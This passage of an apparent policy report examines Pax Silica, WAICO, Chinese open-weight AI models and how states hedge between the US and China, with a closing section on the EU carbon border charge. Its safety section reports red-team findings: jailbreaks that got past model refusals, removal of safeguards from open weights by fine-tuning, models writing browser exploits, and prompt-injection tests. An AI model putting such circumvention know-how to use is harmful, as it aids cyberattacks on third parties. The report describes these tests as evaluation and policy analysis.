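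The allies wanted business for their companies and a say in the bank's rules, and judged that both would be easier to get as members. China kept a little over a quarter of the votes, enough to block major decisions, which need three-quarters. Even so, the bank worked with existing lenders rather than setting up a separate system. It signed a co-financing agreement with the World Bank in April 2016. Of its first four loans, approved that June, three were for joint projects with the World Bank or other established development banks. The older lenders' environmental and procurement standards generally applied to those projects.

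Later events are mixed. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the bank suspended its business in Russia and Belarus, although China had not joined the sanctions. In June 2023, Canada froze its ties with the bank after a Canadian executive resigned and alleged that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank denied the allegation.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank shows that American displeasure alone doesn't keep allies out of a Chinese-led organisation when membership is valuable and does little harm to their relations with Washington. It also shows that members who belong to existing institutions can pull a new one towards established rules. But WAICO mostly lacks the conditions that produced these results. The bank had to borrow on international markets, so it needed a good credit rating and a reputation for careful lending. Its planned capital of $100 billion gave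 European governments a reason to join. WAICO has neither that discipline nor that incentive, and the signatories named so far include no NATO member and none of America's main Asian allies.

A loan also limits a country's later choices less than a computer system does. A road funded by the Asian bank can connect to one funded by the World Bank, while software written for Chinese chips may need expensive changes to run on American ones. If technical dependence is what hardens blocs, joint projects would have to include compatible technology, and shared membership alone would help less than it did with the bank. A Western testing institute might start by assessing models jointly with WAICO, perhaps as an observer.

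## Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to club access

A country doesn't have to join WAICO to use Chinese AI. A ministry in Ghana can download an open-weight model from a public website without approval from Beijing or Washington. So a country without access to an AI safety club's chips or closed models may still have AI worth using.

### What a download provides

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what users gain from open weights. They can run the model on their own machines, send no data to its developer, adapt it, and pay only for computing. The developer can't change or withdraw it later. After Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 for eighteen days in June 2026, a government may prefer a weaker model if nobody can cut off its access.

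The model still needs chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, one copy takes up 3,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a ministry would need at least 22 of them, or about half as many if it compressed the model further. It would need far more to serve a whole civil service. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran that Chinese model on H200s and two newer Nvidia chips. A country that wants the best Chinese models may therefore still want the club's hardware.

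Few countries have much of this hardware. According to a 2024 count cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI chips, and nearly half of those regions were in the United States and China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries.

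A government without chips can rent the model instead. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so Chinese models aren't always cheaper. A government that rents from Moonshot also gives up the main advantages of open weights, because Moonshot can see its data and close its account. It could instead rent from a local cloud company, if one has enough chips.

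Smaller models are easier to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card perform at least as well as the frontier models of a year earlier. But any downloaded model needs staff who can install it, secure it and adapt it to local languages. It also doesn't improve by itself, so its users depend on the developer to release the next one.

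### How far behind the best models are

At the start of December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this from a general index of ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 64 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 became the first publicly available closed model to match Kimi's score of 337. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The leading model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

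The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same measure. A government that wants a model nobody can withdraw can choose a non-Chinese one, but at present it gives up about three months of progress by doing so.

The lag is longer for hacking skills. In October, the research group Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. That score falls between those of GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), which came out in March and April, six to seven months earlier. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison predates Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

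Two governments got similar results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but found its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, from the previous December.

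Tests that developers can't see in advance tend to show a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. In CAISI's programming results, GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on a well-known public test and by about 36 on a private one that CAISI wrote. Developers can train a model to do well on public tests, intentionally or not, so three months is probably an optimistic estimate.

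| Who measured | Model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 at release, 3 in December |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Several | General, private tests | 8 to 10 |

How much the lag matters depends on the task. According to the consultancy Trivium China (2026), Chinese models are spreading because they are good enough and cheap enough for many low-risk uses. A tax office would lose almost nothing by sorting letters with a model that is six months out of date. A bank would lose more, since criminals may attack it with a newer model.

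### Downloads and actual use

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people in each country run Chinese models, because downloaded models don't send usage data to anyone. The available figures each measure something slightly different.

Downloads are the easiest measure of adoption to count. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, slightly more than American developers. But one company's automated system can download the same file thousands of times, and a download by a curious student counts the same as one by a hospital. Adapted versions are somewhat better evidence because someone had to make them, though many may have hardly any users. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly adapted models as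 well as downloading them.

Paid traffic is a closer measure of real use. OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models, reported in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models had handled about 13 percent of its traffic over the previous year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Its customers are developers who like to try different models, so the share among ordinary companies is probably lower. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain a larger share of repetitive automated work, while closed models may keep an advantage where developers can learn from users' feedback.

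In January 2026, Microsoft roughly estimated that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had more than half of the market in Belarus, more than two-fifths in Russia, and between a tenth and a fifth in African countries such as Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. It also estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. These figures cover DeepSeek's own free service, which runs on the company's computers, so they are weak evidence of how many Africans run downloaded models. Belarusians and Russians also can't easily use American chatbots, and Microsoft sells a product that competes with DeepSeek.

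Governments have used both American and Chinese models. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on American models. A project led from Chile built Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, on Llama, from the American company Meta. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the US government plans to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to promote American models, as Chinese ones spread in parts of the developing world.

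The evidence suggests that Chinese models are easy to get almost everywhere and popular with developers. It doesn't yet show that many governments in Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America depend on them.

### What safety testers found

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used well-known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to turn 10 known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks without mentioning a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

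The nonprofit SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused when AISI tested it, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, to complete safety work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple methods that never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the two governments had found similar weaknesses in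 earlier Chinese models.

These tests probably understate the danger, because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals. AISI found in 2025 that this could be done in minutes with a few dozen training examples. The resulting model still has real abilities. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

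GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could trick it into working for an attacker. None of 31 publicly known methods succeeded. A government choosing a model, like any other user, has more reason to care about this result than about whether the model would help a criminal attack a bank in another country, which is the kind of problem safety clubs are meant to solve.

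### What this does to a club

As in the payoff model, a good free substitute gives an undecided country less reason to pass a testing law to gain access to the club's technology. A country that stays out has no duty to test the AI model it uses instead. Its citizens can also run that model on private machines, where no developer watches for misuse.

Even if every country joined, the club wouldn't solve this problem completely. A member's testing law could cover hospitals, banks and cloud companies that use Kimi, but the police wouldn't know about a copy on a criminal's own server. The club could reduce the danger at its source only if governments controlled which weights their own developers published. For the most capable open models, that mainly means the Chinese government.

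The club can still offer a head start. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers get something similar. Anthropic, for example, at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A club could promise its members' banks and power companies this kind of early access.

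Under O'Keefe's plan, a state could join, collect its chips and leave. Early access would also help with this problem, because a member that left would keep what it had already repaired but lose early access to later models. But Washington would have to be willing to share, and when it partly lifted its controls on Mythos 5 in June, it restored access only to American organisations.

Uren (2026) argued that month that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. This seems too strong, since in October Epoch AI still found a gap of six to seven months, which is long enough to fix a lot of software. But Uren is right that restrictions on closed models can only delay the spread of these abilities.

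Open-weight models may weaken the club, but they also make the two blocs less distinct. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica but has built a national model on Qwen. Its engineers can run that model on American chips, and could later move much of their work to Ergo or Llama. Switching away from either side's models is therefore easier than it would be if each ran only on its own side's hardware.

### Does restricting access make the danger worse?

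*The Open-Weight Paradox*, written by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District and published in April 2026, argues that restricting open models may move the danger to places without oversight. If governments cut off access and offer no supervised alternative, people will use AI through informal channels, depend more on foreign clouds, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. The paper suggests that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more of this activity where auditors can see it. In the longer run, it proposes that an international agency oversee chips that can prove how people are using them.

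A club should take the first half of this argument seriously, because Indonesians will not stop using AI if the club refuses Indonesia and offers nothing else. But the evidence for the argument is weaker than it looks.

The paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools, and the growth of Hugging Face. The smuggling shows that some people evade controls, but not how many others the controls stopped. The survey covers employers' bans on public AI tools, mostly closed services such as ChatGPT, not restrictions on open weights. Hugging Face grew while open models were freely available, so its growth can't show what happens when governments restrict them. To support the argument, a study would need to compare similar countries with and without restrictions.

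The proposed remedy also has problems. The main risk the paper identifies is that people can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing, but its first rule for chips would log only training runs above a set size, and someone could strip out the safeguards in a smaller run. Another rule would tie the most capable models to approved machines to prevent unauthorised copying, but those models would then no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. The paper acknowledges that older chips would work without these controls for years, that governments could misuse the controls, and that restrictions can reduce danger in some cases, particularly with extreme capabilities. Its narrower claim, that a restriction works better when people have a supervised alternative, is more convincing than the broader claim in its title.

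### Do chips split while models spread?

According to its AI-generated summary, a commentary in Caixin Global predicts that AI hardware will divide into American and Chinese systems while models continue to cross between them. Customs officers can count chips and stop them at a border, but a government that wanted to ban downloaded models would have to police every developer and company. The commentary considers this partial split the worst outcome, because the world would pay for two chip industries and two sets of standards without becoming safer.

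A Chinese model can work properly on American hardware. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on Nvidia chips, and reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on two benchmarks.

But chips also move between the two blocs. Washington has allowed sales of the H200 to China, smugglers have brought in other chips, and Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia until the November rule restricted this. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites people working in China's AI industry who say Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the leading ones. As long as that is true, countries that buy Huawei's chips will want Nvidia's as well. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, but that doesn't amount to a split, which would require countries to use only one side's chips.

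Models may also spread less freely than the commentary suggests. It claims that distillation, training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, leaves almost no trace. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company of distillation on an industrial scale through large numbers of fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, Anthropic found traces, although only after the copying had happened.

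A split in hardware could eventually divide models too. If Chinese developers began to design their models mainly for Huawei's chips, a country with Nvidia chips might get slower versions or get them later. The commentary's prediction currently holds fairly well for models that are already public, but it depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish new ones.

### If Beijing closes its models

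In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. China's Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, according to Fortune (2026), and the proposals covered both open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links the idea partly to Chinese concern about American models such as Mythos.

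Park describes a system with three levels. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and officials could bar the release of the most sensitive models abroad. The scope and timing were still undecided.

China has reasons both to keep its models open and to restrict them. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US congressional commission USCC, describes open development and fast adoption as the centre of China's AI strategy, which American chip controls have partly encouraged. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) warns that limits on downloads would make Chinese models less appealing around the world. But Trivium China points out that attackers could use a powerful Chinese open model against China, or against other countries that would then blame Beijing.

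So far the models have stayed open. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told the Asia Society that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, four months after the Reuters report, but Reuters had not named Moonshot among the companies at the meetings. Whether Alibaba and Z.ai publish the weights of their next leading models will be a better sign.

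If Beijing closed later models, countries that had already downloaded Kimi could keep using it, but it would become outdated. By Raschka's measure, a country still using K3.1 Pro in December 2027 would be about fifteen months behind the closed frontier. Access to an American-led club would then be worth more. But China could also offer its newest models only to WAICO members or to governments it trusted. That would turn an alternative that any country can use into a second club, and it would harden the blocs more than anything WAICO has done so far.

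## How states between the two powers have responded

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025. The government joined Pax Silica the following June and signed WAICO's founding agreement three weeks later. Because the law predates both memberships, it does not show that clubs spread safety rules.

Other swing states followed the same order. The table lists the groups each has joined and its most substantial known step on AI safety or chip security.

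| Country | Joined | Main step on AI safety or chip security |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica, June 2026; WAICO, July 2026 | AI law, November 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Pax Silica, January 2026 | Security regime for American chips at its main AI company, 2025 |
| Singapore | Pax Silica, December 2025 | AI safety institute, 2024 |
| India | Pax Silica, February 2026 | AI safety institute announced, January 2025 |
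| Malaysia | WAICO, July 2026 | Permits for re-exporting American AI chips, July 2025 |
| Brazil | WAICO, July 2026 | AI bill passed by the Senate, December 2024 |
| Kenya | WAICO, July 2026 | Joined the international network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 |

An earlier step can still be a response to a club, because a government may change its rules in advance to look like a better candidate. Both groups are also so new that a law drafted in response to either could hardly have passed yet. Still, anyone who credits a club with one of these changes has to show that the country was seeking membership, and the Emirates and Malaysia were seeking chips.

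### Security rules in exchange for chips

G42 is the main AI company in the Emirates, and American officials had long worried about its ties to Chinese suppliers. In late 2023 it said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and the following April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it, but it still couldn't get the best chips. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that in October 2025 Washington approved chip exports to the Emirates only for American companies such as Oracle, after the Emirates agreed to invest in the United States in return. G42's own licences were still held up, and the company was relying on its safeguards against chips being diverted to China to get them.

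The approval came in November. In a release carried by Medianet (2025), G42 announced that the chips would operate under a compliance regime developed with American guidance. G42 says it screens staff, restricts access to the machines, logs activity on them and keeps them separate from other systems. In February 2026, a month after the Emirates joined Pax Silica, The National (2026) reported that G42 also plans to continuously verify the location of its American chips and track their use cryptographically.

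Access to chips very probably did change G42's behaviour. The company wanted chips it couldn't buy elsewhere, so it built controls to meet a condition of the Commerce Department's licences. But G42 was seeking those licences before Pax Silica existed, and the controls protect chips from theft and misuse without requiring anyone to test a model before release. G42 hopes that other Pax Silica members will copy its February plan, which would spread a security norm through the club itself, but so far the plan is one company's statement of intent.

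In July 2025, days after press reports that Washington planned to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to re-export American AI chips or ship them through the country. The requirement is legally binding, and the timing suggests that Malaysia acted because it feared losing access to the chips. Malaysia gained little from the requirement, as the US Commerce Department still put it in November 2026 on a list of five countries with a higher risk of diversion.

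Malaysia and Indonesia have both preferred to negotiate with Washington bilaterally. Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 and Indonesia signed one in February 2026, both with provisions on critical minerals (Simanjuntak, 2026). Such deals offer investment and market access without the visible alignment that comes with Pax Silica. Malaysia's agreement, as signed, had a mild exclusivity clause that let Washington terminate the deal if Malaysia made a trade agreement with another country that threatened essential American interests. Both countries still joined WAICO in July 2026. WAICO is not a trade agreement, so Malaysia's clause presumably didn't apply.

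### What Kazakhstan got from each side

Kazakhstan's law sorts AI systems into three degrees of risk, according to EY (2025), but each system's owner decides which applies. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment* lists the law's bans on systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or detect their emotions without consent. The law also requires labels on synthetic content. These rules look more like the EU's AI Act than like anything in the Pax Silica Declaration or WAICO's agreement.

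Kazakhstan mainly wanted hardware from the United States. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and that the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Washington had therefore granted access to the chips before Pax Silica had any members. In June 2026, the month Kazakhstan joined, its AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a planned $10 billion site with 100,000 AI chips. Membership may have helped secure the agreements, or both may have resulted from the same effort to build closer ties. The minister plans to commission the first 186 megawatts in 2027, so Washington still has time to refuse licences.

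China is also cooperating with Kazakhstan on AI through projects that do not appear to depend on WAICO. On August 18, 2026, four days after Reuters revealed the American draft letter on exclusive membership, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) also describes joint work on models for managing water and a course in China where Kazakh engineers learned to use AI on satellite data.

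American objections then seem to have become more direct. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) cites a regional news site's report that Paul Kapur, an assistant secretary of state, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern that Kazakhstan belonged to two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. Around the same time, President Tokayev praised WAICO and told Xinhua that Kazakhstan's approach to fair access to AI was in line with China's. In late October Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups and was the only Pax Silica member in WAICO.

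Kazakhstan can wait because the United States needs it too. Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the origin of 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American reactor operators, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no commitments on data sharing, computing access or controlled technology, so Washington would find it hard to identify an obligation that conflicts with Pax Silica. In January, before WAICO existed, Helberg distinguished cooperation on minerals from cooperation on semiconductors, which raises more sensitive issues.

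Uzbekistan, which has joined only WAICO, would like a similar position. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, told a forum in August, "As a developing country, we want to have access to all available technologies." He said American companies have the most advanced chips and models, while China offers open-source models that cost far less.

### Singapore and India joined with their rules already written

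Singapore had a public toolkit for testing AI systems in 2022 and a safety institute in 2024. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Singapore therefore had testing and some enforcement before Pax Silica began, and the declaration did not require it to add to either.

Simanjuntak sees the signature as an easy way for Singapore to stay on good terms with Washington without breaking with Beijing. In a 2026 survey by the Singaporean institute ISEAS, 66.3 percent of respondents from Singapore said they would side with China if they had to choose, up from 47.1 percent the year before. Yet American forces use Singapore's bases. Singapore's trade ties with China and its defence pact with the United States have little to do with AI safety.

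India announced a safety institute in January 2025, and its guidelines that November relied mostly on existing laws. When India joined Pax Silica, it also signed a bilateral statement with the United States. Lokmat Times reports that this statement contains the same kind of pro-growth pledge as the later AI Opportunity Statement. The bilateral statement is therefore unlikely to prompt new safety rules.

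Membership didn't give India secure access either. After Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June, India asked for reassurance that it would not happen again. Simanjuntak suggests that Southeast Asian countries negotiating as a group might ask for guaranteed notice before any future cut-off. A safety club could offer that without giving up much, which would make the promise of access more believable.

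### Testing spread through a network with nothing to withhold

Kenya took a different route, through the international network of AI safety institutes. In 2025 it joined Singapore, Japan and others in the network's joint tests, one of which examined models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Joint testing is better evidence of a spreading safety norm than a signature, because people in several countries had to agree on a method and then use it. Singapore helped lead the work, which fits the prediction in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that technically capable swing states would act as brokers.

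Kenya took part in joint testing exercises even though its access to chips didn't depend on doing so. Testing practices can therefore spread without a club, at least when they require little of a government and come with expertise it wants. Passing a law that makes developers submit to such tests is harder, and joint exercises don't oblige Kenya to pass one.

Kenya has been a major non-NATO ally of the United States since 2024, but it still joined WAICO. Brazil joined on the same day and sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). Brazil's Senate had passed a risk-based AI bill nineteen months earlier, so WAICO can't have inspired it. Both countries had taken part in discussions at the G7 summit in France a month before they signed.

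Their interest in WAICO probably has more to do with their lack of engineers and computers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A club that offers governments only safer AI is offering something they want less than engineers and computers. But if a club does offer those, the buyer may do only what the licence requires, as G42 did.

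### What 1,041 policy documents show

International bodies' documents give a more hopeful picture than the record of individual states. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, reports on a project at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy that analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over about a decade. The essay names eight of them: the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The researchers found that the bodies had similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, although they had expected a split along geopolitical lines.

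Turobov calls the pattern "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules serve the same purpose. On transparency, for example, APEC emphasises human officials who authorise AI-assisted decisions. ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local context, while the G20 relies on shared principles that members can apply in their own way. Each approach lets someone examine and contest a decision made with AI. Turobov argues that this makes cooperation possible without uniform rules, and that it should outlast changes of government because the bodies reached similar priorities by facing similar problems.

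*Pragmatic Pluralism* (Turobov, 2026) summarises an earlier stage of the project, which covered 327 documents that APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 issued between 2015 and 2024. ASEAN, for example, hedged in its documents by acknowledging China's Global AI Governance Initiative while promising to work with the United States on compatible approaches (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025). *AI's shadow global governance*, published by Arab News, draws a similar conclusion from clusters of AI policies, in which Spain's thinking is close to that of Latin American governments.

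This is decent evidence that governments' stated aims don't fall into two camps, but much weaker evidence against blocs. The United States and China both belong to the UN, the World Trade Organization, APEC and the G20, whose joint texts have to be acceptable to both and so tend to leave out whatever divides them. Agreement between NATO and the African Union is more informative. The essay also doesn't explain how the researchers decided that two rules were equivalent, and a generous reader could call almost any two transparency policies equivalent.

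The documents can't show whether a country enforces its principles, and countries that agree entirely on accountability could still depend on computers that can't run each other's software. Turobov is most convincing on the narrower point that a club doesn't need members to copy its laws. The club's safety condition could be that a country's own system catches dangerous models before release, which Malaysia and Kenya could do in different ways.

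### The last time Washington asked countries to choose

In 2020, the Trump administration's State Department launched the Clean Network, a campaign to keep Chinese companies out of telecoms, cloud services, apps and undersea cables. Its main target was Huawei, which sold equipment for 5G phone networks. By the end of that year, the department counted more than 50 countries, including 26 of the EU's 27 states, and about 180 telecoms companies as members.

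Far fewer countries excluded Huawei. There is no reliable worldwide count, partly because some governments kept Huawei out without announcing a ban. In June 2023 the European Commission reported that ten EU members had used their legal powers to restrict or exclude Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier. Even if all ten were Clean Network countries, more than half of the EU members Washington had counted in the network had not done so two and a half years after that count.

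Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia have kept both Chinese and Western suppliers. Brazil's government endorsed the Clean Network's principles in November 2020, during a visit by an American official, but a year later it held its 5G auction without barring operators from using Huawei. It set stricter security rules only for a separate government network. Kenya's main operator built its 5G network with both Huawei and Nokia. Malaysia's first national 5G network used Ericsson, but the company building its second one chose Huawei and ZTE in 2025. Phones still worked in these countries because all the suppliers built to common standards.

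Where countries excluded Huawei, the US campaign often wasn't the main reason. India left Chinese companies out of its 5G trials in 2021, after a deadly clash with Chinese troops on its border. Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its networks. Washington then cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in its future equipment. Britain reversed its decision in July. The chip restrictions worked because they made buying from Huawei a worse option, which persuasion had not done.

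The Clean Network is a reason to discount both sides' membership figures, since a country can sign a declaration and keep buying from the rival. It may also make hedging look easier than it will be in AI. A country that gave up Huawei could turn to Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung, none of them American. But no third country sells chips comparable to Nvidia's best, and no common standard lets software written for Huawei's chips run unchanged on Nvidia's.

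### Why governments keep both

Price explains much about which AI models countries use, but little about why they join groups such as WAICO. Khodjaev wanted Chinese models because they are cheap, but Uzbekistan would save the same money whether or not it belonged to WAICO.

Public opinion doesn't predict membership well either. Singapore and the Philippines are the only Southeast Asian members of Pax Silica, but their views were far apart in the ISEAS survey, in which 76.8 percent of respondents in the Philippines would choose the United States over China. Even in the Philippines, protesters marched in June against the industrial zone that Washington is planning under Pax Silica. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* reports estimates given to the Philippine Senate that the zone would bring about 200,000 jobs and $70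 billion of investment over ten years. Domestic politics may decide whether a government can keep its promises to a club, but it doesn't explain why Singapore and the Philippines signed.

Another theory, from Shkurti Özdemir's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (2026), is that the two groups recruit from different levels of one supply chain rather than from rival ideological camps. This fits Japan and South Korea, which make chips. But it doesn't explain why Indonesia and the Philippines, both major producers of critical minerals, joined different groups. Singapore and the Philippines both cooperate militarily with the United States, which favours the view that membership follows security ties. Kazakhstan is harder to explain this way because it joined Pax Silica despite belonging to a Russian-led military alliance.

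Fear of dependence is the most convincing explanation for Kazakhstan's double membership. The Belfer Center's *Kazakhstan* describes a government that leans towards China as protection against Russia, and towards the United States, Europe, Turkey and others as protection against both. Its officials quietly worry about relying too much on Chinese technology. The wait for an American export licence, and then the cut-off of Anthropic's models, gave it equally good reasons not to rely on the United States. Washington had made its own supply look unreliable, which strengthened the case for double membership shortly before Washington objected to it.

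### When keeping both stops working

A country can stop hedging in one layer of technology and continue in another. In 2021 the Emirates suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because Washington wanted limits on Huawei's role in their phone networks, and they kept Huawei. G42 later gave up Chinese hardware to get American chips, which cost the country much less than rebuilding its phone networks would have. That left the Emirates using Chinese equipment for phones and American equipment for advanced AI. This arrangement can last as long as neither supplier demands that the country use only its technology.

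If American certification ruled out Chinese chips, the Emirates could afford separate sites for each supplier, while Kenya might have to choose one. Hedging would also end if leaving one side's system became so expensive that threats to leave were no longer believable. The Belfer Center thinks Kazakhstan has room to manoeuvre at this early stage but may lose it if American and Chinese technology continue to separate.

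States already have little room to work with both powers on large computing clusters. Kazakhstan's planned site would hold 100,000 chips, many of them much faster than an H100. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at about 760 H100s, so the site could rent less than 1 percent of its capacity to Chinese developers before its suppliers needed Washington's permission, even if Kazakhstan remained a member of both groups.

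## What the EU carbon border charge led China, India, Brazil and South Africa to do

Carbon policy has a long enough record to show what governments do after years of foreign pressure to change their laws, while AI clubs are too new. In 2019 the EU began to discuss charging importers for the emissions from making certain goods, and its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) has applied such a charge since January 2026. Brazil, South Africa, India and China, which coordinate their positions in climate negotiations as the BASIC states, have jointly condemned the mechanism since 2021. Over the same period, each has introduced, extended or raised its own carbon price.

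### How the charge works

Factories in the EU's carbon market need an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU's carbon border charge, known as CBAM, puts a matching cost on imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen, so that production doesn't move to countries with looser rules. On December 1, 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to add 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). This would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion, as Yicai Global's *China Seeks Public Feedback on Impact of EU Expansion of Carbon* (2026) reports.

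An importer establishes how much carbon dioxide the producer released per tonne of product, using verified records or an EU default figure. The importer then subtracts an amount for the free allowances that European producers still get. The EU cut these allowances by only 2.5 percent in 2026, according to ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets, but it will phase them out by 2034. The importer owes one certificate for each remaining tonne of carbon dioxide, less a deduction for any carbon price the producer has already paid at home.

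The price of a certificate follows the auction price of EU allowances. S&P Global (2026) reported a price of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026. Importers owe certificates for goods brought in since January 1, 2026, but can't buy them until February 2027, so other governments have so far been reacting to a charge that nobody has paid.

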